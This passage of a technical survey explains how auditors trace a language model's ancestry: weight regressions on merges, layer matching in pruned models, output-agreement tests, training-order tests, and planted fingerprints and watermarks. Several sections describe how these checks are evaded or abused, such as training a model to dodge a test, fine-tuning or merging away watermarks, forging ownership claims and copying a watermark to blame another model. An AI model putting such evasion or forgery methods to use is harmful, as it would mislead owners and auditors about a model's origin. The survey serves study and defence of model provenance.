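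Geometry explains why an ordinary fine-tune can score as high as 0.25. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes of one base, with equally large, unrelated changes. The average of the two candidates is closer to the base than either candidate is, and therefore also closer to the suspect. Its squared error is exactly a quarter lower than that of either candidate alone. With three such candidates, the reduction would be a third, which is above the threshold if the tool measures squared error. Including the base among the candidates avoids this, because no mixture would fit better than the base alone.

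### When the list of candidates is incomplete

A regression can divide a model only among the candidates the auditor supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch, not a new merge. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool Monarch and two decoys as candidates, it assigned a proportion of 1.000 to Monarch and almost nothing to the decoys.

With Monarch's parents listed in place of Monarch, the regression assigned one of them a coefficient of 0.44. AlphaMonarch inherited part of that model's task vector through Monarch, so the coefficient reflects real ancestry. But an auditor who read it as part of a merge recipe would wrongly conclude that the developer had merged the grandparents directly. The tool did not label the result a merge, because the mixture removed too little of the error.

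An auditor should examine the remaining error before quoting any proportions. In the Rio case, the merge left only 1% to 3% of the squared difference unexplained, so a third parent was unlikely to have had a substantial share. A large remainder can mean that a parent is missing, that the developer trained the model further, or that the merging method added noise. Adding plausible candidate parents, including known merges, helps distinguish these explanations.

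### Matching the layers of a pruned model

These regressions require models with the same shape, which rules out pruned models. Zhu and colleagues handle those by applying their activation-matching test to every pair of layers.

The researchers applied the test to Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta says it made by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. The smaller model has 28 layers instead of 32, and each MLP has 8,192 hidden units instead of 14,336. The researchers compared all 896 pairs of layers between the two models and counted a pair as a match if the test gave a value below 0.0001. If these values behave like p-values, fewer than one false match would be expected among 896 unrelated pairs.

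All 28 layers of the pruned model matched a layer of the larger model, in the original order. Only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth layer, starting with the first of these. Matching the hidden units in the first layer also showed that the surviving units were spread across the whole range of the original 14,336. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pruned models.

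| Pruned model | Larger model | Layers matched | Pattern in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 | 1 to 6, then 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31 and 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 | 1 to 15, then 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | Every layer, in order |
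| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | In order, with gaps |

A missing match does not prove that a layer is new. In Llama 3.2-1B, layers 7 to 11 matched every third layer of the larger model from 9 to 21. If the pattern continued, layers 12 to 14 would come from layers 24, 27 and 30, but the test found no match for them. Meta may have retrained these layers too heavily for the test to detect a match, or made them another way.

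The order of the matches is also informative. A single layer could match because someone trained it to imitate the original, but a long series of matches in the right order is much harder to explain without inherited weights.

### Transplanted layers and added layers

A developer can also take only some tensors from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a hybrid architecture, and some of its layers come from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' embeddings and first layers one tensor at a time by matching the rows of each matrix.

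| Tensor | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| MLP gate | 0.517 |
| MLP up | 0.716 |
| MLP down | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The researchers conclude that the models probably share the embeddings and some of the attention matrices. The p-value for the attention output is weak evidence on its own, since the smallest of eight independent p-values would be 0.01 or lower about 8% of the time by chance. The MLP result is puzzling because only one of the three MLP matrices matches. A test that combined all these tensors would show that the models are related, but not that some parts show no sign of it.

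Adding layers to a model can change the numbering of its existing layers. SOLAR-10.7B (a different model from Solar Open 100B) was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. One way to do this is to follow layers 1 to 24 of one copy with layers 9 to 32 of another. Layer 25 of the new model would then descend from layer 9 of the old one, so comparing layers with the same number would miss the relationship in the upper half of the new model.

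Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner returned "no match" for SOLAR and reported the different number of layers. It does not search for shifted layers, and it skips its layer-by-layer comparisons when the layer counts differ. Its stored samples would not help, because the sampled positions depend on the layer number, so layer 9 of one model and layer 25 of another are sampled at different places in the matrix. The same limitation applies to merges that stack layers from several models, which the decomposition tool rejects.

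An auditor with the full weights can find layers copied to a different depth by comparing every layer of the suspect model with every layer of the possible parent. If one model has 48 layers and the other has 32, this takes 1,536 comparisons. If the developer left the width unchanged, ordinary cosine similarity may be enough, and a parent layer that the developer used twice should match two layers in the suspect. Some tools compare only layers with the same number, or skip models of different depths, so a "no match" from them is not evidence that a model is independent.

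## Tracing a model from its outputs

An auditor cannot compare weights if a company offers the suspect model only as a chat service or through an API (an interface through which other programs send it queries). She can only choose prompts and read the replies. The replies can still provide evidence of descent, because a fine-tuned model keeps many of the patterns in its parent's outputs, even which word it uses when several would fit. Unrelated models share many of these patterns too, so she needs to know how much agreement to expect between models with no common ancestry.

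Details of the service can mislead someone tracing a model. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts for each prompt reveals the model behind it. The method worked perfectly during development. On new pairs, it gave a usable measurement for only half of them, and it detected only half of the related pairs among those. Matching counts are good evidence that two services use the same tokenizer and prompt format, but unrelated models can share both.

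### Model Provenance Testing

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a simple procedure, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS:

1. **Collect outputs.** The auditor prepares T short unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and records the token each model considers most likely to come next. If a service picks tokens at random, she repeats the prompt and takes the most frequent one. She avoids sentences that nearly every model would finish in the same way.
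2. **Measure agreement.** For a candidate parent *f* and a suspect *g*, the agreement is μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)], the share of prompts on which both give the same token.
3. **Set a baseline.** She measures the suspect's agreement with several control models that are not its ancestors, which gives μ₁ to μₘ.
4. **Compare.** For each control, a z-test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as μ − μᵢ if the suspect were no closer to the candidate than to that control.
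5. **Correct for multiple tests.** She sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and requires the *k*-th to be at most 0.05/(m − k + 1), a rule called the Holm–Bonferroni correction. She names the candidate as the parent only if it passes every comparison.

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 and with three controls on 540, 500 and 480. The p-value against the closest control is about 0.00015, and the other two are smaller. All three are below their thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the candidate passes. If the suspect had agreed with the candidate on only 560 prompts, the p-value against the closest control would be 0.18 and the candidate would fail.

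The correction limits errors from an unlucky choice of prompts, but it does not protect against an unrelated model that really does resemble the suspect. With 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the same agreement rates of 56% and 54% would give a p-value of 0.002, even though similar training data could easily produce a two-point gap.

### Results and the choice of controls

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Bench-A contains 100 fine-tunes of ten well-known models, and Bench-B contains several hundred smaller and more varied models. The auditor did not know the parent in advance, so the method had to pick one from all the original models in the benchmark. Precision is the share of named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the method found.

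| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, the researchers report 90% to 95% precision and 80% to 90% recall. With more prompts, the test finds more true parents, but its precision falls because it also starts to detect similarities unrelated to descent. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most gave about the same accuracy with only 500 prompts.

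Bench-A's precision is a poor measure of false accusations, because every suspect model in it had a parent on the list and the only possible mistake was to name the wrong parent. Bench-B is more informative because it also includes 148 models with no known parent.

The results depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B. A model specialised in code, for example, needs other code models as controls, or ordinary similarities between code models will look like descent.

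Even ten controls can be too few if none resembles the suspect closely enough. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied the test to Pythia-1.4B and a second version that its developers had trained on the same text collection with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while none of the ten controls from Bench-A agreed with Pythia-1.4B on more than 65%. The p-value was about 0.00001, so the test would have wrongly identified one model as the other's parent. One real fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B agreed with it on only 77% of prompts, less than the second version did.

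Kuditipudi and colleagues call the two models independent. That may be slightly too strong, since Ritch found that the corresponding 410-million-weight models started from the same random weights. But neither of the two was derived from the other, and their nearly identical training data is the most likely reason for the high agreement.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that can tell whether one model descends from another, even when unrelated models share the same training data. Language models retain text from late in training better than earlier text, because later text partly overwrites the effects of what came before. The researchers call this palimpsestic memorisation, after manuscripts in which traces of erased writing remain visible. A fine-tuned model inherits this pattern from its parent, while a model trained separately on the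 same texts in a different order does not.

The owner of the possible parent takes a sample of *n* training texts and notes the step *tᵢ* at which the model saw each one. She then obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each text and computes

ρ = Spearman(log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so subtracting the score from an unrelated reference model removes much of the noise. If the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, ρ should be close to zero. The owner converts it to a p-value with

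t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. A correlation of 0.02 is not statistically significant with 1,000 texts (t = 0.6), but with 100,000 texts, t is 6.3 and the p-value is roughly 10⁻¹⁰.

The test is valid if the owner shuffled the training data at random, as most developers do. It requires no assumptions about the suspect, and publishing the order does not make false positives more likely. Running the test requires the order, however, and most developers who publish weights do not publish their training data, so usually only they can run it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a result.

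### Results with query access

The researchers tested 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo models, using 100,000 texts of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of the Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for all the OLMo ones. The test missed two small Pythia fine-tunes, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.64. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1.

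The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. The model published as Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data, but its correlation with the order of the original data had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Its developers had probably trained it on the original data.

A good reference model can greatly lower the test's p-value. When the researchers tested Pythia-6.9B-deduped on 20 million tokens without a reference model, the p-value was 0.21. It fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to about 10⁻¹⁹ with Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on almost the same texts in a different order. Few other models have such a similar counterpart to use as a reference.

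Services that return only text can still be tested, though it is harder. The auditor submits the beginning of each training text and checks whether the suspect model produces the correct next token. A test of OLMo-7B with three million beginnings and one reply to each gave a p-value of 0.00016. The researchers estimated that a typical test would cost $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The number of queries may be a bigger problem than the cost, because a provider could easily notice millions of fragments and block the account.

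### Results without query access

Sometimes the auditor has only text that someone else generated, such as the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of linking such text to a model.

The test that needs less compute counts how often short phrases from the text appear in each batch of training data and checks whether later batches have more matches. For text from an unmodified Pythia-6.9B checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After the checkpoint was trained for another 10,000 steps, even 19 million tokens only brought the median down to 0.044. That is far more text than one account is likely to produce, but the test might still be useful for studying a whole platform.

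The other method needs much less text but more computation. The owner returns to a checkpoint from near the end of training, shuffles the remaining data and trains several new copies on it. If the text came from the owner's released model, that model should assign it a higher probability than the copies do. With tiny models of three million weights, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. The test lost its power after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

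For OLMo 2 7B, the researchers used existing checkpoints that had seen the last part of the data in different orders. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave a p-value above 0.06. The researchers had only two copies to compare with, and the text came from a model that had not been fine-tuned. The result is promising for unmodified models, but it does not show that an auditor could identify a fine-tuned model from a few posts.

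### LeaFBench and newer methods

LeaFBench, the benchmark on which REEF and HuRef had mixed results, also evaluates methods that use only a model's outputs. Its 149 test cases include fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, as well as the same models with different system prompts or with a search tool that adds documents to the prompt. The best output-only methods compare how models' outputs change when the prompt changes slightly.

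*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called ZeroPrint. It replaces words in a piece of code with similar words, converts the prompts and replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimates how strongly each change in the prompt affects the reply.

SetPrint, by Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), swaps neighbouring letters in five words of the prompt instead. For each of 16 altered prompts, it computes the direction *rᵢ* in which the average reply moved. The score for a source S and a suspect T is

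τ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

Here K is 16 and r̄ is a model's average change. Subtracting r̄ removes a model's general reaction to misspelt prompts, so the score depends on whether both models react alike to the same misspelling. When the researchers shuffled one model's reactions, the method did no better than chance. The method needs 200 replies from each model.

Stemma, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), tests a suspect model with multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly. It shares only its name with Krishna and Jain's work on model identity. For each question, the source must clearly prefer one wrong answer and still choose it when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. Stemma puts 40 such questions to the suspect, each with its options in four different orders. The reasoning is the same as with the bamboo slips in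 the Llama3-V case.

In one demonstration, the source model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers class as unrelated, matched the source on 10. On randomly chosen questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

Stemma was tested on its developers' own set of 770 model pairs, not on LeaFBench. The pairs are drawn from 56 models and include unrelated models with similar architectures and training recipes. The table shows the share of related pairs each method detected at a 1% false positive rate.

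| Method | LeaFBench | Stemma's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| REEF (reads internal values) | 63.4% | not tested |
| SetPrint | 40.3% | not tested |
| ZeroPrint | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| LLMmap (classifier trained on models' replies) | 25.3% | 10.2% |
| Model Provenance Testing | not tested | 19.4% |
| LLMPrint | not tested | 7.1% |
| Stemma | not tested | 87.8% |

Stemma has a large lead over the methods tested with it, but its developers chose both the test pairs and the other methods' settings. LLMPrint, which uses optimised prompts on which the source model narrowly prefers one token to another, shows how much these choices can matter. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported high detection rates and almost no false positives for LLMPrint on nearly 700 derivatives of five models. An independent test of Stemma on LeaFBench would show whether its lead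 holds elsewhere.

### Changes that cost the most accuracy

Chat templates caused the largest loss of detection in these results. Stemma's developers sent plain text to the original pretrained models but queried many of their derivatives through chat templates, as a real service would. Under these conditions, no rival method detected more than 19.4% of related pairs, whereas the best rival detected 81.6% when every model received plain text. An auditor who controls the source model should therefore query it in the same format as the suspect, if she can find out that format.

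System prompts and sampling settings seem to matter less. The developers also ran a second test on models with system prompts, role-play instructions, added documents and different sampling settings. When the source was a chat model, ZeroPrint detected 61% of related pairs in the second test, compared with 47% in the main test. When the source was a pretrained model, it detected none in the second test and 2% in the main test. The two tests used different suspects, so the increase for chat models does not mean that system prompts help detection. Stemma detected 93.5% of all related pairs in the second test.

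An auditor can reduce the noise from random sampling by collecting several replies to each prompt. ZeroPrint's AUROC on LeaFBench rose from 0.607 with one reply per prompt to 0.720 with 20, and further replies brought little improvement.

Heavy fine-tuning can defeat the tests, but it often makes the model less capable. Three of the four Pythia fine-tunes with the weakest palimpsestic results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than their parents. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the derivatives LLMPrint missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability. These models evaded the tests by accident, but someone who knows a test can train a model to evade it, for example by changing the model's answers to the public question set that Stemma draws from. Stemma's developers did not test such attacks, and they warn against using its score as the only basis for an accusation.

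### Searching among many possible parents

Testing a suspect model against candidate ancestors one at a time produces more false matches as the list of candidates grows. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole list together and returns a set of likely ancestors, which may be empty.

They measure the distance between the suspect's reply and each candidate's reply on every prompt. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally close to the suspect. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt 1,000 times. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it into the set and test the rest again. They stop when the closest remaining candidate is no closer than chance would explain.

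The researchers tested this on 455 models with up to three billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. Methods that tested each pair separately increasingly named a parent when the list contained none.

"Provable" refers to a guarantee that, with enough prompts, the set will contain all the true ancestors at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits missed ancestors but not false accusations, since a set containing every candidate would also satisfy it. The proof that the method finds exactly the right set assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate. Models with nearly identical training data, like the two versions of Pythia, could violate that assumption. The method is therefore better suited to choosing models for closer examination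 than to proving ancestry.

### Distillation

Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, so an auditor trying to prove it has to rely on the model's behaviour or on records of how the developer obtained the training data. Behavioural evidence is ambiguous, because fine-tunes of the teacher can also resemble it, as can unrelated models trained on the same web text.

LeaFBench and Stemma's benchmark both include distilled models, but, as with SELF, a match may identify only the model that supplied the student's weights. High detection rates on these benchmarks therefore do not show that a method can identify the student's teacher.

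The palimpsestic test might help, because a student trained on a teacher model's outputs is not independent of the teacher's training run. Traces of the order of the teacher's training data could in principle pass to the student through the teacher's text. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, so it is unclear whether enough of the signal would survive in a student trained on outputs. A positive result would also not show whether the suspect model had inherited the teacher's weights or learned from its outputs. Watermarks that pass from a teacher's text into a student can give clearer evidence, but only if the teacher's owner added them beforehand.

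Without such marks, the best behavioural evidence is a set of rare errors that the suspect model shares with the alleged teacher but not with comparable models. The auditor should also test earlier versions of the suspect model. If an error appears in a version that predates the alleged teacher, it must have come from somewhere else.

Similarity scores don't show which model was trained on the other's outputs. The resemblance claimed in July 2026 between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Kimi, Qwen and GLM could be explained by Anthropic training on the Chinese models' outputs or by the Chinese developers training on Claude's. Five months earlier, Anthropic had accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of training on Claude's outputs. Resemblance to models from three different companies could also come from something they all share, such as web text full of chatbot replies.

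To support a claim that Claude had learned from these Chinese models, an auditor would need to show that Claude resembles them more than other recent models resemble one another, and that the resemblance first appeared after the Chinese models were available. Even then, the auditor could not rule out a common source for both. Claude's weights are private, so outsiders cannot check whether any were inherited.

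Anthropic based its February 2026 accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax mainly on account and query records, not on a comparison of the models. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data.

Such records can show who queried a model, when and about what, which no similarity score can. But outsiders have to trust the company's account of them unless it releases the underlying logs. The records also do not show what happened to the replies after they left the service, so they do not prove that a developer trained a particular model on them. Matching the logged replies to unusual errors in a later model would help to establish this, as would the accused developer's own training data and logs.

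## Fingerprints and watermarks planted before release

Before releasing a model, its owner can plant something in it that other models are very unlikely to have by chance. This avoids much of the ambiguity of comparing outputs. The owner can teach the model secret replies, add a secret pattern to its weights, or make its text carry a statistical watermark. All of these can work when the suspect model is available only as a service. If its weights are public, comparing them directly is usually simpler.

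### Secret questions and answers

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the method. The owner trains the model to give a fixed reply to a prompt that combines randomly chosen text with the instruction "FINGERPRINT". To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the same prompt and checks for that reply.

Fingerprint triggers made of random text are easy to filter out because they have high perplexity, meaning a language model assigns them low probability. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 1,813 for the triggers used in instructional fingerprinting, compared with 60 for ordinary instructions. FPEdit instead uses short natural phrases, which averaged 43. In one example, the trigger is "MODEL OWNER" and the reply is "MICROSOFT".

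FPEdit also replaces training with a direct edit. It treats a matrix W in the MLP as a lookup table. The trigger produces a list of numbers *k*, and the layer passes on W*k*. The researchers work out which output *v* would lead to the secret reply, then look for a small change Δ that makes (W + Δ)*k* close to *v*. For a single pair, and without FPEdit's extra safeguards, the solution is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (1 + ‖k‖²)

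For another input *q*, the edit changes the layer's output in proportion to *k*·*q*, so it barely affects inputs unlike the trigger. The full method also restricts Δ to directions that ordinary text does not use, and avoids disturbing pairs it has already planted. Planting ten pairs in Llama 2 7B took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

### How much a match proves

Suppose an unrelated model gives the right reply to a secret question with probability 0.001. If the replies are independent, the model answers five out of five questions correctly with probability 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. The owner does not need every reply to match, because the probability of at least five matches in ten questions is still only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

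Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, require only two matches in ten replies. This gives a false positive rate of about 0.0045% if a model without the fingerprint has a 0.001 probability of giving each chosen reply. That assumption is cautious for the models they tested, which gave the chosen replies with a probability below 0.0005 before fingerprinting.

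These probabilities are tiny only if the replies are hard to guess. If an unrelated model would give each reply 30% of the time, it would match on all five questions with probability 0.24%. "MICROSOFT" is a poor reply to "MODEL OWNER" because any model that Microsoft trained might give it.

The matches must also be independent. As Russinovich and colleagues describe it, instructional fingerprinting uses the same reply for every secret question. If an unrelated model answered every nonsensical question with that reply, it would match every time, so the second to fifth matches would add almost no evidence to the first.

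Leaks of the secret prompt-reply pairs weaken this evidence the most. Anyone who learns the pairs can train them into an unrelated model, and pairs that reach the web can end up in training data. If there is a 1% chance that the suspect model learned leaked pairs, the probability of five matches without shared weights is about 1%, even if multiplying the individual match probabilities gives a far smaller number. A marked model can also output its secret reply unprompted. Russinovich and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from an instructionally fingerprinted model without a prompt, and three contained the secret reply. Revealing the pairs in a dispute lets the other side block them, so an owner should keep some in reserve.

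### Committing to the key before a dispute

A dishonest accuser could ask a suspect model odd questions, record its replies and claim to have planted them, and every reply would match. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore require a timestamped commitment to the owner's model, questions and replies. For example, the owner can publish a hash of all three together with a random string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but she cannot later change them without changing the hash.

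If the timestamp predates the suspect model's release, the owner cannot have copied the replies from it. The timestamp also helps if a thief plants his own pairs in a stolen model. Both sets of pairs then work, and the earlier commitment shows who had the model first.

Russinovich and colleagues make forgery harder by using a hash, rather than the owner's choice, to determine the replies. They hash each question together with the full list of questions and a list of 256 allowed replies, then use the last byte of the hash to select the reply. They calculate that the probability of guessing all *k* replies is at most (1/256)ᵏ.

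But an accuser needs only two matches in ten, and she can try as often as she likes. Suppose she finds ten questions that the suspect model answers with replies from the list. Each time she reorders the list, the hashes reassign the replies, and about one ordering in 1,500 gives at least two matches. A computer could find such an ordering almost immediately, so this method needs a timestamp too.

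A timestamp does not stop an accuser who prepares a false claim before the suspect model exists. Liu and colleagues made image inputs that caused many independently trained classifiers to give the same wrong answer. Their false claims succeeded even against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. A judge should therefore also test the committed questions on unrelated models, and fix the required number of matches before seeing the suspect model's outputs.

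*FIT-Print* (2025) noted that no trusted institution yet existed to register fingerprints. Liu and colleagues suggested a public bulletin board with reliable timestamps as one solution.

### A keyed pattern in the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) plants a pattern in the weights instead of question-and-answer pairs. The owner chooses one MLP matrix and adds a random number to each of its weights. These numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The owner then releases the model and keeps the list of numbers, ξ, as the key.

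The test needs only text from the suspect. The owner runs the text through her unmarked model and computes the gradient *g*, which shows how changing each weight in the chosen matrix would affect the text's probability. The test statistic is

ψ = Σ ξᵢgᵢ / (σ√Σ gᵢ²)

Adding the key makes the marked model more likely to produce text with a positive ψ. If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because a weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal. This is true whether a person or another model wrote the text. A ψ of 3 therefore gives a p-value of 0.0013.

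The p-value is valid only if the owner drew the key at random before seeing the text. An owner who tried thousands of keys on the same text would eventually find one with a high ψ, so she should commit to this key in advance as well.

### A watermark in the outputs

A common output watermark changes how a model picks its next token. A secret key and the previous few tokens determine a "green" list, which contains a share γ of the vocabulary. The model's software raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before picking one. A text of *N* tokens, G of them green, then gets the score

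z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 25%, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A count of 80 is 4.9 standard deviations above that.

A watermark added as an extra step during text generation works for a service that the owner runs, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out that step. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student model can learn to produce watermarked text by imitating a watermarked teacher, which builds the watermark into the student's weights. The paper also found that fine-tuning on ordinary text can remove the watermark. It also describes how an adversary could copy a watermark this way and use it to attribute harmful text to someone else's model.

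*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) writes the green lists directly into the last matrix, which turns the model's internal values into token scores. Its detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the unmarked one. Unlike GaussMark, it gives no exact p-value, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. The threshold therefore has to be set using comparable unmarked texts.

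### Training on watermarked text

Watermarked text can leave a trace in a model trained on it, even if the model's developer did not know about the watermark. This effect is called radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used Llama 2 to write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the first Llama model on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text.

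To test an open model, the owner feeds it watermarked text, records the token it predicts at each position, and counts how many predictions are on the green list set by the two preceding tokens. If the model was never trained on text with this watermark, the count follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability γ. The researchers scored 225,000 predictions with γ at 25%, so a green share of only 25.4% was enough for a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

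The test must count each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once. It must also skip predictions whose preceding tokens appeared earlier in the input, because a model can reproduce a watermark from its input. Without these rules, the text-only version of the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked data.

| What the owner has | Watermarked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
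|---|---|---|
| Open model and the watermarked training text | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text replies and the watermarked training text | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open model only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text replies only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The strength of the trace depends on the watermark's design. When all the training text was watermarked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ if the green list depended on one preceding token, but only about 0.04 if it depended on four. A second fine-tuning on human-written text also weakened the trace, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a model with 10% watermarked data.

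Later work shows that fine-tuning can weaken a deliberately planted watermark. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce watermarked text, then fine-tuned it for mathematics or a particular language. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of texts detected as watermarked fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject or language used for fine-tuning and 28–40% elsewhere.

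These figures are for individual texts, and a trace too weak to detect in one text may still be detectable when many are pooled. If the green share is 26% instead of 25%, the green count is on average 0.3 standard deviations above the expected count in a text of 200 tokens, but 11 standard deviations above it in 225,000 predictions. Scharff and colleagues did not run a pooled test, so their results do not show that the trace had disappeared.

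A positive radioactivity test is evidence that the suspect model, or one of its ancestors, learned from watermarked text. It does not show that anyone copied weights or that the developer queried the owner's model, since the text could have come from the web. Data owners can also plant marks in their own texts to help detect whether a model was trained on them.

### What survives, and the cost in capability

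Wang and colleagues compared FPEdit with instructional fingerprinting after several common changes to the models. The table shows the share of secret replies the models still gave. Each figure is an average over four models, except for the merges, which used only Llama 2 7B.

| Change | Instructional fingerprinting | FPEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88% | 98% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 81% | 99.6% |
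| 4-bit quantisation | 90% | 99.5% |
| Merge with 20% of an unmarked model | 31% | 99% |
| Merge with 30% of an unmarked model | 25% | 58% |

Even a 58% match rate, or five or six matches in ten, would be overwhelming evidence if the replies were secret, independent and each had only a 0.001 probability of occurring by chance. Wang and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0%, which they measured by asking the marked models 1,000 ordinary questions. That test shows that the secret replies do not disrupt normal use, but it does not measure how often unrelated models give those replies to the secret triggers.

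System prompts can hide a fingerprint without any change to the weights. When Russinovich and colleagues tested the method from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), its success rate fell from 100% to below 10% under a system prompt that asked for a style such as pirate talk. Their own method trains with varied system prompts, and the probability of its replies stayed above 99% with random questions.

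Bakshi and colleagues tested watermarks in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example instructions and answers.

| Watermark | Unmodified | 4-bit quantisation | Instruction-tuned, news text | Instruction-tuned, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Learned from a watermarked teacher | 99% | 98% | 95% | 9% |
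| GaussMark | 85% | 85% | 78% | 30% |

An auditor testing an instruction-tuned suspect model should therefore also have it continue ordinary text, where more of the watermark may remain. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also found that quantisation had little effect, and that most watermarks survived pruning.

Watermarks are less likely to survive merging. Scharff and colleagues found that GaussMark's detection rate fell from about 89% to 34% when the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked one. They made a learned watermark more durable by mixing the model with its unmarked base at every training step and training the mixture to produce the watermark. With one merging method, this raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points.

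In tests, fingerprints and watermarks usually reduce a model's capability only slightly. FPEdit barely changed average performance on 20 benchmarks, while instructional fingerprinting changed several scores by more than 2%. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with GaussMark and 63.0% without it, while two other models scored slightly higher with the watermark. OpenStamp had no statistically detectable effect on three benchmarks.

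Fingerprinting can still impair a model. Russinovich and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3 8B's mathematics score by 6.2% when the secret questions were in natural language. They also found that making the scalable method withstand system prompts caused the model to follow ordinary system prompts less reliably, which benchmarks without system prompts would not detect.

### Models that are already public

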